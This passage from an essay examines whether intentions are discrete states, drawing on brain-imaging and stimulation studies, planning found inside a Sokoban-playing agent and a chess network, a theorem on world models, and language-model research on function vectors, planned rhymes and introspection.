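In *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain*, Haynes, Sakai and colleagues (2007) tried to identify people's intentions from brain scans. While being scanned, eight people privately chose whether to add or subtract two numbers they had not yet seen. After a delay of 2.7 to 10.8 seconds the numbers appeared, followed by a screen with four possible answers in random positions, so nobody could plan a particular button press during the delay.

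Haynes and colleagues trained classifiers, much like the probes used on neural networks, on the activity in one small sphere of the brain after another. In the front part of the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, a classifier identified the hidden choice to add or subtract 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Average activity there was the same for both choices, and only its fine spatial pattern differed. The researchers leave open whether adding and subtracting have separate small clusters of cells or whether the same cells take part in both patterns.

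Once the numbers appeared, classifiers could no longer decode the choice from this region but could decode it from one farther back. An intention could remain functionally discrete even if the brain region encoding it changed. But at this stage the experiment could not separate the intention from preparation for the button press, so activity in the second region may not have reflected the intention.

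Chun Siong Soon and colleagues then tested how early such information appears by having people press a left or right button whenever they liked and report when they had decided. *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008) reports that prefrontal and parietal activity contained information about the choice up to 10 seconds before people were aware of it. *The Unconscious Formation of Motor and Abstract Intentions* (Soon, 2017) reports that choices were predicted with about 60% accuracy in this study and two follow-ups. Activity at the very front of the brain and towards the back of its inner surface predicted what people would choose, while activity in the pre-supplementary motor area predicted when.

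Predictions from the early signal were only 60% accurate, so the signal may be just a leaning towards one button. On Bratman's account, an intention must settle what to do, which a leaning does not. In one follow-up, the patterns at the front of the brain became more stable as the conscious decision approached, which suggests that the choice took shape gradually.

### Producing the wish to move

Surgeons sometimes apply a weak current to the brain of an awake patient to map it before operating. Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009), in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, did this with seven patients. Stimulating the right lower parietal cortex gave patients a strong desire to move the opposite hand, arm or foot. Stimulating the left made them want to move their lips and talk. When the current was stronger, patients believed they had made the movement, although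 their muscles showed no activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex, farther forward, made patients' mouths and limbs move, but they firmly denied having moved.

*Consciousness, decision making, and volition* describes experiments by Fried and colleagues in which a weak current applied to the supplementary motor area caused an urge to move a specific part of the body, and a stronger current made that part move.

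These experiments are the closest human equivalent to steering a neural network, and they show that activity in these regions can cause a feeling of wanting to move. But a patient who suddenly wants to move a hand has no plan that the movement serves and hasn't settled on doing anything. The current seems to produce something more like a desire than an intention.

*Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* (Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues, 2025) describes a man whose arms and legs were paralysed and who had 96 electrodes in the hand area of his primary motor cortex, the last stage of the cortex before movement. When a computer detected that he was trying to close his hand, it stimulated his forearm muscles to close it. On average, activity in his primary motor cortex rose within about 120 milliseconds of the moment he said the intention began.

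The researchers could also block the movement after he had tried to make it. When they did, he dated his intention about 200 milliseconds earlier than in trials where the hand closed, so his report of when the intention began depended partly on what happened afterwards. The finding comes from one man with an unusual condition, but it is a reason for caution about every experiment that times intentions by a clock, including Libet's.

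### The case against discrete intentions

Uithol and colleagues think the results disagree because researchers are looking for a kind of state that does not exist. They say the usual notion treats intentions as both functionally discrete and independent of context. On this view, my intention to grasp an apple is the same today as last week, whatever the apple's colour, the room I am in or my reason for wanting it. Yet the reported sites vary with the kind of action, and include speech areas for the intention to speak. The reported times range from a fraction of a second to 10 seconds before a person is aware of deciding.

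This disagreement is weak evidence by itself, because one experimenter measured attention to an intention, another a hidden choice and a third a felt wish. Their main argument concerns the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe. They consider its front part the most likely location of intentions, because it helps people put one task aside, do another and return to the first.

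In an experiment by Fuster, Bodner and Kroger (2000), monkeys heard a tone and then had to press the colour that went with it. The researchers recorded more than 300 prefrontal cells. Some responded only to the tone or only to the colour, but many became more active in the gap between the two, as if they were holding the connection in memory. These cells' firing kept changing as the trial went on, which counts against the idea that such a cell carries the intention to press red, because a discrete intention should stay the same until the action is complete.

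Brain imaging gave similar results on a larger scale. Prabhakaran and colleagues found that the front of the lateral prefrontal cortex was more active when people had to deal with verbal and spatial information in combination than separately. Ranganath and colleagues found more activity on its left side when people had to recall more specific visual details. If this region held abstract intentions, details of the situation should matter less there.

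Uithol and colleagues conclude that actions result from many processes that continually affect one another and respond to the surroundings. Someone looking for spaghetti in a supermarket must order many small steps and rearrange them when something gets in the way. Botvinick and Plaut had already built neural networks that simulate routine human actions without an explicit hierarchy of goals and subgoals.

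This evidence tells against a cell, or a region, that stays in one state throughout an action. It does not exclude a stable state spread over many cells. With the two directions used earlier, *v₁* = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 and *v₂* = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, suppose that *v₁* carries the intention to press red and *v₂* the stage of the trial. Activity might change like this:

| Stage | Activity of the four cells | Reading along *v₁* | Reading along *v₂* |
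|---|---|---|---|
| After the tone | (2.5, 0.5, 2.5, 0.5) | 3 | 2 |
| Before the press | (0.5, 2.5, 0.5, 2.5) | 3 | −2 |

Every cell's firing changes, but the intention stays equally strong. One can therefore accept the recordings from the monkeys and still think that Haynes and colleagues decoded a real but distributed intention. Experiments are needed to determine whether the brain keeps an intention separate from its context in this way.

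### The same intention in a new setting

To test whether the brain codes an intention the same way in different contexts, researchers can train a classifier to identify people's intentions from brain activity in one context, then test it in another. Wisniewski (2018), in *Context-Dependence and Context-Invariance in the Neural Coding of Intentional Action*, reviewed 11 studies of context, but only six had done this. In five of the six, the classifier still worked in at least some regions, for instance when people had chosen a task freely in one condition and followed an instruction in the other. Wisniewski suggests that the brain uses both context-dependent and context-invariant codes for intentions. For example, brewing green tea and brewing black tea may share a pattern of brain activity, while making tea with a teabag and performing a Japanese tea ceremony may not.

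The contexts in those studies were rather abstract. Uithol, Görgen, Haynes and colleagues (2023) used everyday ones in *The effect of context and reason on the neural correlates of intentions*. Participants saw a photograph of a breakfast table or a supermarket with a sentence about their situation, for example that they had poured some milk and put the lid back on. They had to imagine themselves there and decide whether to open something or place it somewhere. After six seconds they pressed a button to indicate their choice.

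The researchers analysed the scans of 26 people. A classifier trained on one context and one reason distinguished "open" from "place" slightly better than chance, and it still did when only the reason changed. When the context changed, its accuracy fell close to 50%.

| Region | Same context and reason | New context, same reason | New context and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parietal | 56.0% | 51.9% | 53.2% |
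| Premotor | 56.2% | 51.6% | 51.4% |
| Prefrontal | 56.2% | 51.8% | 52.3% |
| Cerebellum | 54.3% | 49.8% | 50.1% |

This is the most direct evidence so far that the neural pattern for an intention depends on the situation, but it is far from conclusive. The classifiers were only about six points above chance to begin with, so a weaker shared signal would be easy to miss. In the parietal cortex, the result with a new context and a new reason was about six times as likely if some information carried over as if none did. The researchers also acknowledge that the changing parts of a pattern may hide a part that stays the same, as happened with the early truth probes in language models.

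### Were intentions ever in the brain?

In *No Intentions in the Brain*, Kalis (2019) accepts the neuroscientific part of the 2014 argument but denies that it threatens intentions. In her view, the idea of an intention as a discrete inner cause comes from philosophers and cognitive scientists, not from common sense. Ordinary people use the word "intention" in many ways, often to assign blame. Joshua Knobe found that they tend to say someone intended a side effect that harms the environment, but not one that helps it.

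Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, Kalis holds that to say someone has an intention is to say that a certain pattern exists in the world. If Charles intends to go to a party next week, he will probably buy a gift, keep the evening free and look forward to it. If only part of the pattern is present, for instance if he keeps saying he will go but prepares nothing, it may be unsettled whether he intends to go, as on Schwitzgebel's account of belief. The pattern extends over days and includes things outside his head, so a brain scan couldn't capture it. Unlike some interpretationists, Kalis insists that the pattern exists whether or not anyone attributes an intention to him.

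Kalis's view fits Charles better than it fits the people who chose to add or subtract. If the scanner had broken down during the delay and everyone had gone home, a participant who had chosen to add would still have intended to add, even though no addition followed and nobody else could have known. Kalis could appeal to what the participant would have said or done, but the obvious explanation of those tendencies is the participant's state during the delay. Her view also implies that intentions cause nothing. She says that people themselves cause their actions, and admits that this kind of causation is just as controversial.

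### Holding machines to the same standard

The human evidence neither shows that intentions are functionally discrete nor rules it out. Researchers can sometimes decode what a person is going to do, and can produce a wish to move, but nobody has removed one human intention and left the person's others intact. Anyone who denies that a machine has intentions because it has no discrete part for each one is therefore applying a standard that nobody has shown people meet. If human intentions turn out not to be discrete, the objection fails, unless its supporters accept that people have no intentions either. Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument about propositional modularity would lead to that conclusion, but it is much harder to believe that people have no intentions than that intentions need not be discrete.

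Removing this objection gives no reason to think that any machine has intentions. In the addition and subtraction experiment, participants retained information about what they were going to do through a delay, before they could prepare any particular movement. This suggests a more reasonable thing to look for in a machine. A network could retain such information whether it stored it in a few units or spread it over thousands.

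## Networks that learned to plan without a planning module

The people in the scanner kept their choice to add or subtract in mind before they could act on it. To find something similar in a trained network, researchers need a task that rewards preparing for later moves. The maze network from 2023 is of limited help because the 11 grids that Mini and colleagues found tracked where the cheese was, not what the mouse would do ten moves later. Better evidence comes from Sokoban, where the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable.

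Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes and four targets. The agent is "model-free", meaning that nobody gave it a model for predicting the results of its actions. Programs that plan by design, such as MuZero, use such a model to try out sequences of moves before choosing one. Arthur Guez and colleagues, who introduced this type of agent in 2019, found that it behaved as if it planned, for instance by solving more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move. But a large stock of learned rules of thumb might have produced the same behavior, so Bush and colleagues examined the network's internal workings.

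In this study, an agent counts as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide what it does. The network has three layers with memory, each holding 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, all three layers update three times, in steps called ticks. This design gives the network an obvious place to keep information about each square, but it doesn't require that information to be a plan.

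### Reading the plan

The researchers used probes to look for the answers to two questions about every square. The first was whether the agent would step onto the square again and, if so, from which direction it would come next time. The second was whether the agent would push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction the next one would go. Each question had five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers depended on the agent's later moves, so the researchers could record them only after each game ended.

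A probe has a list of 32 weights, *wₖ*, for each answer *k*. It computes *wₖ·g* for each answer, where *g* is the list of 32 numbers that a layer holds for a square, and picks the answer with the highest result. These probes did far better than others that were given only the board. Adding the numbers for the neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network evidently stores its plan for each square at that square. Drawn as arrows on the board, the answers usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, with some mistakes.

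Bush and colleagues then read the plan repeatedly as it formed. In one level, the arrows first led a box to a target by a short route down a corridor, but the box would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. A few ticks later, the arrows took the box a longer way round. In another level, the arrows first sent two boxes to the same target, although one of them could reach no other target. By the fifth tick, the other box had a different target. Bratman requires this kind of consistency of intentions but not of desires.

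The researchers also changed some levels during play. When they blocked a planned route with a wall, the agent planned another. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it changed its plan in only some levels. The researchers suggest the agent may treat certain routes as complete and stop looking for better ones. If so, it is a little like Bratman's traveller, who reconsiders when his flight is cancelled but not whenever a better option might exist.

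The routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets until they met, and several grew at once. This resembles bidirectional search, which can greatly reduce the number of sequences to check. With three options at every step, there are 59,049 possible ten-step sequences, but two five-step searches have only 486 between them. Most planning programs in reinforcement learning search only forward, so the agent's method differed from the usual one. The evidence for this resemblance is descriptive, though, and comes largely from examples in levels that the researchers designed to make plans easy to see.

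### Changing the plan

To test whether the plan controls behaviour, Bush and colleagues steered the agent by adding *wₖ*, the probe's weights for an answer, to the activations at a square. They used 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. Without steering, the agent took the short route. The researchers added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted the steering as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

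| What they changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's walk | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The same, with random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| The same, with random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The agent had to solve the whole level, so a successful change to one box's route must have left the rest of its behaviour intact. This is some evidence of functional discreteness, although the other three boxes stood next to targets, which made the rest of the behaviour easy to preserve.

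Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on the same type of agent, using difficult standard levels. If *h* is the activation and *p* the probe's weights for a direction, their edit is

*h′* = *h* + *p* · max(0, *α* − *p·h*)/(*p·p*)

This raises the probe's reading to *α* if it is lower and otherwise changes nothing. With *α* set to 30, a reading of 12 rises by 18 and a reading of 35 stays the same. The edit redirected a box in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. Some failures make sense, because the agent resisted pushing a box against a wall if it would later have to get the box off again. Edits to the agent's own walking worked only 7.1% of the time on average, which suggests that it plans mainly in terms of where the boxes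 will go.

When the researchers stopped imposing a poor plan, the agent usually made a better one and followed that. This looks like weak commitment, because a person who intends something normally keeps to it without such support. But the edits changed only one square, and the old plan may have remained on the others. Bush and colleagues kept their "never" patterns in place at every step, so their success rates don't show that a new plan would last by itself either.

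### Playing for time

If the agent plans, extra time should improve its plans. Bush and colleagues gave it 15 more ticks of computation by making it stand still for five steps, and the plan they decoded with probes then predicted its later moves more accurately. They also compared copies of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training. The more accurately probes could decode a copy's plan, the more additional levels it solved when given extra time.

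Taufeeque and colleagues found that giving the agent six thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. In levels it solved only with this extra time, it would otherwise have pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

They also found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step slightly reduces its reward. Most of these loops begin in the first five steps of a level. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the plan scored 51 at the start of a loop, compared with 68 at similar moments outside loops, and it then improved faster than usual. Forcing the agent to think for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. When the researchers trained new agents that received a smaller penalty for waiting than for moving, waiting replaced much of the circling. An interpretationist would say that the agent circles to gain time to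 plan, and here the internal evidence supports that description.

### Where the plan is kept

Bush and colleagues thought that the agent searched by comparing and revising plans. The 2024 study found no internal estimate of each plan's value and no sign of rival plans held at the same time, so it tentatively concluded that the agent did not search.

Taufeeque and colleagues' 2025 study of path channels found that most of the 59 channels that carry the plan each represent a single direction of movement. High activity at a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in that direction. Small patterns of weights extend a route one square at a time, and weaker patterns turn it round corners. At an obstacle, activity becomes negative, and the same weights carry the negative values back along the route and erase it.

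In a level with two equally good routes for a box, the network initially represented both. Each route's activity suppressed the other's until only the slightly stronger one remained. When the researchers removed the weights that caused this suppression, both routes stayed active. The network can therefore hold competing plans and select one, using the strength of activity as a rough measure of value.

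Some of the network's channels store plans for later. Suppose two boxes must cross the same square in different directions at different times. A long-term channel holds the direction of the second push well in advance, and that direction enters a short-term channel only after the first push. This is the network's closest parallel to the intention of Bratman's traveller, who decides early to fly on Sunday and does other things in the meantime.

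Directly changing the movement channels altered the agent's next action as intended in 88.1% of cases. The researchers think earlier probes worked less well because they also drew on channels that merely correlate with the plan. Of the network's 96 channels, 21 had no clear meaning. Wiping the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced performance by 41.3%, so the path channels don't matter more than the 37 non-path channels merely because there are more of them. The researchers also found the same main mechanisms in four separately trained networks.

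The agent prefers short routes, but no part of the network represents the idea that shorter is better. Training penalized the agent for every step, yet the activity along a route does not weaken as the route gets longer. The agent usually takes the shorter route because it connects a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The preference resembles the chess program's tendency to bring its queen out early, even though the plan it affects is in identifiable channels of the same network.

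### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, combines a neural network with a hand-built search that tries out moves. The network can also play alone, choosing a move after a single pass through its 15 layers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found that the network looks ahead in some positions even without the search. This is a less clear example of planning emerging without a planning module than the Sokoban agent, because the network learned by imitating the results of the hand-built search.

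"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" describes an experiment in which activations from a slightly altered position were inserted into the network one square at a time. Replacing the activations on the square where the player's following move would land had an unusually large effect on the choice of the current move. The paper also identifies a component that carries information from that square back to the square of the current move. Cutting this link made the network less likely to choose the right move.

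*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces of look-ahead in a chess network up to the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though the evidence for the seventh was weak. The network also considered alternative lines of play, and often switched to another line when Cruz disrupted the squares that mattered to the first. It used different components depending on where the opponent recaptured and whether checkmate was near. The network seems to look ahead using several related mechanisms rather than one unit.

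A network can contain a good plan and not follow it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read a provisional move from each of Leela's layers and collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different one. Look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. A probe could identify the player's move after next with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved.

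In 87.3% of these puzzles the winning line involved a sacrifice, but the network usually chose a quieter move. Its late layers favour safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues steered it to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. They also found that the search that supplies its training targets gave the correct move 93.1% of its weight on average, so the preference for safety probably came from other positions where caution is sensible.

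A line of play that the network works out and then rejects doesn't determine what it does, so it is at most an option the network has considered. A probe for future moves therefore can't identify an intention unless researchers also show that the plan it detects controls what the network does next, as the edits in Sokoban did.

### Must a capable agent know its world?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general argument, proving that anyone who can query a sufficiently capable agent can work out from its choices how its environment behaves. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that the agent sees everything and can get from any state to any other. The agent must always make the same choice in the same circumstances. Each goal it receives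 is either a sequence of up to *n* steps to complete in order or a choice between such sequences, and its chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible.

Let *P* be the probability that a certain action in one state leads to a certain other state. The agent's choices then determine an estimate *P̂* that satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*)/((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

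If *P* is one half and the agent is perfect (*δ* = 0), the error is at most 0.1 when *n* is 51 and at most 0.05 when *n* is 201.

The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose that pushing a stiff door opens it 70% of the time. An agent achieves its goal if it presses a red button and the door then opens at most *k* times in ten pushes, or if it presses a blue button and the door then opens more than *k* times. A perfect agent presses the button with the better odds. If *k* is 6, the chance of at most six openings is 35%, so it presses blue. If *k* is 7, the chance of at most seven is 62%, so it presses red. The switch at seven out of ten reveals the probability of 0.7, although the agent never stated it.

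The result does not cover agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can perform perfectly without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities. They also recovered a fairly accurate model from an agent that failed completely at some longer goals but did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random or cannot fully observe their environment. The extension to random choices requires *δ* to be below one half and gives a less accurate estimate.

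A world model alone is not an intention, because it describes what would happen after each action without settling which action to take. An agent that wants the door open and one that wants it shut could use the same model, and in the theorem the goal comes from outside the agent. Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem also does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. Even a giant table like Ned Block's, listing the best action for every goal and history, would meet their conditions. The agent "contains" a model only in the sense that someone could recover it from the agent's choices.

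The Sokoban agent has only one task, so the theorem does not apply to it, but the 2025 study found part of a world model in its weights. The patterns that lengthen a route encode where each move leads. The agent's plan for the current puzzle is in its activations, which roughly fits Chalmers's division between standing and active attitudes.

### Acting from habit

Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* that agents that merely react, without planning, can still have intentions. They compare model-free agents to System 1, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking, which he contrasts with the slow, effortful reasoning of System 2. They warn that psychologists dispute this division, but their argument relies only on the observation that people do many things intentionally out of habit. For example, an experienced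 driver changes gear on purpose without first working out what will happen.

Ashton and Franklin also draw on R. A. Duff's legal definition of intention. A person acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want it, believe that the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. An agent trained with rewards might be said to want what its training rewarded. Training also made the agent more likely to choose actions that tended to produce that result, and Ashton and Franklin suggest that this may stand in for the belief. They admit that this may be "stretching belief too far", since an agent without a model does not know what its action will lead to.

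Another of Duff's tests is whether the agent would consider its action a failure if a given result did not occur. Many agents learn to estimate future reward, so a researcher could look for something like disappointment when the result is missing. Ashton and Franklin also count necessary means as intended, so a system that recommends videos to keep people watching might intend to change their tastes if it could not succeed otherwise.

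The argument is narrower than its title suggests. "Model-free" describes how an agent learned, and model-free training can produce an agent that plans, as it did in Sokoban. The argument matters most for agents that only react. It gives stronger support to the claim that these agents act intentionally than to the claim that they have intentions about the future. An agent can do the first without the second, as when a driver changes gear on purpose without having planned to.

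Ashton and Franklin conclude that such an agent may count as intentional only when taken together with the environment that trained it. The maze mouse is a difficult case for this view, because its training is equally consistent with an intention to reach the cheese and an intention to reach the corner.

### Which mechanisms are dedicated?

Nobody designed these plans, preferences or habits into the agents, although the Sokoban network's designers did give it a memory laid out like the board. These states are all emergent in the sense that they were learned. They differ in whether they have a mechanism that is "dedicated" in the other senses of the word, and in whether they belong only to the system as a whole.

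| | Localised | Reserved for one job | Functionally discrete | Found only in the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban plan | Partly: many channels, but each square's plan is stored at that square | Largely | Partly: researchers can change one route and the agent can still solve the level | No |
| Sokoban preference for short routes | No | No | Not shown | Yes |
| Leela's look-ahead | Partly: particular squares and components | Not shown | Partly: it can work normally without deciding the move | No |
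| World model in the theorem | Not required | Not required | Not required | Possibly |
| Habit-like intent | Not required | Not required | Not required | Yes, and perhaps only together with the training environment |

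## Candidate intentions in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program picks one and adds it to the text. This procedure doesn't require the model to settle on anything beyond the next token.

In *Intention-like representations in language models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams asks whether language models contain states that work like intentions. He compares two kinds of internal state with five marks of intention from the philosophical literature. He explains these marks in *Iwan Williams*, an AITEC Philosophy Podcast interview about the paper.

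Intentions direct behaviour. If the fridge is empty, a person who believes there is beer in it should drop the belief, while a person who intends there to be beer in it should go and buy some. Intentions can concern the distant future, as when someone intends to retire in their sixties. They can also be abstract. For example, an intention to get a well-paid job leaves open which job, when, and how to get it. Williams takes the last two marks of intention, commitment and a role in planning, largely from Bratman. A person who intends something has settled what to do, looks for a way to do it, and rules out conflicting plans.

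Williams thinks a state may have some of these marks and lack others, and that there may then be no clear answer to whether it is an intention. He does not offer the marks as a definition.

### Vectors that set a task

Given the text "rich: poor, young: old, big: small, up:", a language model will probably continue with "down". The prompt never mentions opposites, so the model must have picked up the task from the examples. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the internal state that carries information about the task.

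They searched among the model's attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. They first recorded each head's average output at the end of prompts with correct examples of a task. Then they gave the model prompts with the answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer showed any task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the correct prompts. A few heads did much more than the others to restore the right answer. The function vector for a task *t* is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

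*vₜ* = Σ *āₜ* (summed over the chosen heads)

In GPT-J, the sum covered just 10 of the model's 448 attention heads. Todd and colleagues then added the vector to the model's activations about a third of the way through its layers. The results below are averages over six tasks, such as giving opposites and naming capital cities, and include only questions that the model could answer after seeing ten correct examples.

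| Model | Shuffled examples | With the vector | No examples | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The vector also works in ordinary sentences. When the researchers added the vector for opposites to sentences beginning "When I think of the word", GPT-J explained the word by giving its opposite 67.7% of the time, up from 0.3%.

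A function vector seems to specify a task, which the rest of the network then carries out. Adding the vector in the late layers has little effect, presumably because too few layers remain to do the task. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) converted function vectors directly into the words they would favour as output. The words were an incoherent mix, even for vectors that led the model to the right answer more than 90% of the time. Nadaf concludes that function vectors encode instructions rather than answers.

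These instructions can have parts. Given a list of countries, a model can copy the first one, copy the last one, or name the capital of the first. Todd and colleagues combined the vectors for these three tasks:

*v*(capital of last) = *v*(copy last) + *v*(capital of first) − *v*(copy first)

With this sum, GPT-J named the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% when given ten worked examples. So the model represents which item to use somewhat separately from what to do with it. The same method worked only 6% of the time when the task was to translate the last word into French.

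Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* that many of the heads that carry function vectors start out in training as a simpler kind of head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Removing the function-vector heads from a trained model greatly reduces its ability to learn a task from examples. The mechanism is therefore fairly localised, and it is emergent in the sense that training, not a designer, produced it.

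### The same task in another format

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that a concept's function vector from open-ended questions is nearly perpendicular to its function vector from multiple-choice questions. They tested seven concepts in four models, using open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. If a function vector carried an instruction such as "give the opposite", it should be much the same in both formats.

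One prompt mixed examples of opposites with examples of English-to-French translation and ended with the word "salty". Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, gave the French translation a higher probability than the English opposite, "sweet", which received only 2%. Adding the vector for opposites from open-ended English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French questions instead raised the probability of the first letters of French words for "sweet". The vector from multiple-choice questions mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, which begins answers in that format. Each vector seems to combine the task with the form of the answer.

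Opiełka and colleagues also searched for heads whose output depended on the concept and not the format. They call the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. The concept vector for opposites made "sweet" more likely by 35 to 54 points, whichever format it came from. But concept vectors did almost nothing when the prompt contained no examples of the task, and they usually had weaker effects than function vectors did in the format the function vectors came from. In each of the four models, none of the five heads that mattered most for function vectors was among the five that mattered most for concept vectors.

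The concept vector has the more stable content, but the function vector can start the task, which makes it hard to identify an intention with either state alone. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that one set of heads may recognise the task and the other carry it out, in which case the intention might be the two vectors together. They also consider it possible that the two sets don't interact and that the concept vector belongs to a backup mechanism.

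Nadaf tested function vectors on 12 tasks in six models, with eight wordings of each task, and got more favourable results. Vectors taken from one wording usually worked almost as well with another. In one Llama model, vectors for forming plurals succeeded 84.5% of the time with the wording they came from and 88.7% with others. However, all of Nadaf's wordings call for an open-ended answer. The two studies are therefore compatible, because a function vector can work across wordings and still fail when a different kind of answer is required.

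Human intentions may also depend on context. In brain scans by Uithol and colleagues, the pattern for an intention seemed to vary with the situation. If so, depending on context can't rule out a model's states as intentions without ruling out human ones too.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Williams's other candidate comes from an experiment on Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked it to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

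The model could have written this line word by word and looked for a rhyme only when it reached the end. To find out whether it did, the researchers built a more readable substitute for part of the network, made up of 30 million features. Each feature is usually inactive and often has a recognisable meaning, such as a particular word or sound. The researchers then traced which features had activated which others. Some features, called output features, make the model more likely to produce a particular output, such as the word "rabbit".

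Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Other features, for words that rhyme with "it", had activated them. The "rabbit" features at the line break then contributed to the choice of the final word.

The researchers tested this in the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they inserted the pattern for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but no longer rhymed. As Anthropic points out, the line had to both rhyme and make sense. In both experiments the model adapted the earlier words of the line to the new ending.

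The same intervention changed the final word only when it was applied at the line break. The "rabbit" features were active only there, and not while the model wrote the rest of the line. The features did not have to stay active, because a language model's attention heads can use activations from earlier positions. A network with fixed weights can store a temporary plan in this way.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or their substitute model may have lacked the relevant features. They say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

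Other models plan rhymes too. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar et al. (2026) used a simpler method that needs no substitute network. They added a vector for a family of rhymes, such as words ending in "-ight", at the end of the first line. In models with as few as a billion parameters, this changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

The researchers also measured how strongly the earlier words of a line point to its ending. In one example, the model had written "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They removed the first line of the couplet, which set the rhyme, and the word "trick", then had the model supply a new last word. If the new word still often fits the original rhyme, the rest of the line must have been leading to that ending.

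### Predicting a word or meaning to say it

Both candidates affect what a model writes, so both seem to direct its behaviour. But Williams notes that the same states can be active while the model processes the whole prompt, before it writes anything. During that stage they direct no output, and may instead describe the text.

The other complication concerns what these states are for. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only pumping is its function in a stricter sense, because hearts exist today thanks to the benefits of pumping. Language models first learn to predict human-written text. A state for "rabbit" at a line break could have developed because it helped the network predict how a poet's next line would end, which seems more like a belief than an intention. Later training on the model's own answers could have favoured the same state because it helped produce good lines. Williams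 therefore thinks the function of these states may vary from model to model. According to Friedman and Duede, he finds it plausible that in some models both candidates have the function of directing behaviour, even in the stricter sense.

Predictions and intentions differ in what counts as the mistake when they don't match what happens. If a speaker says "bread" when a listener expected "rabbit", the listener's expectation was wrong, but if the speaker meant to say "rabbit", the speaker misspoke.

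*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic published in 2025, describes an experiment in which researchers asked a Claude model what word came to mind after a sentence about a crooked painting. They wrote the model's reply themselves, using an unrelated word such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model typically answered that the word was an accident.

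The model could have reached this answer just by noticing that bread has nothing to do with paintings. So the researchers ran the conversation again, adding the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations from before the reply. The text was the same, but the model now accepted the word as its own more often. In one case it made up a reason for choosing it. Its answer must have depended partly on its earlier internal state and not only on the text.

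This is some evidence that the model treats a mismatch as a fault in the output, as a speaker who has misspoken would. But the model may only be checking whether the word was likely given its earlier state, which requires only a prediction. The added pattern also contains only the concept of bread, not a decision to say "bread". Lindsey's results for "rabbit" are better evidence that a state directs output, because there the state shaped a whole line in advance. The models' ability to recognise their own output was unreliable, though the most capable models tested generally did best.

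### Rabbit, habit and plan B

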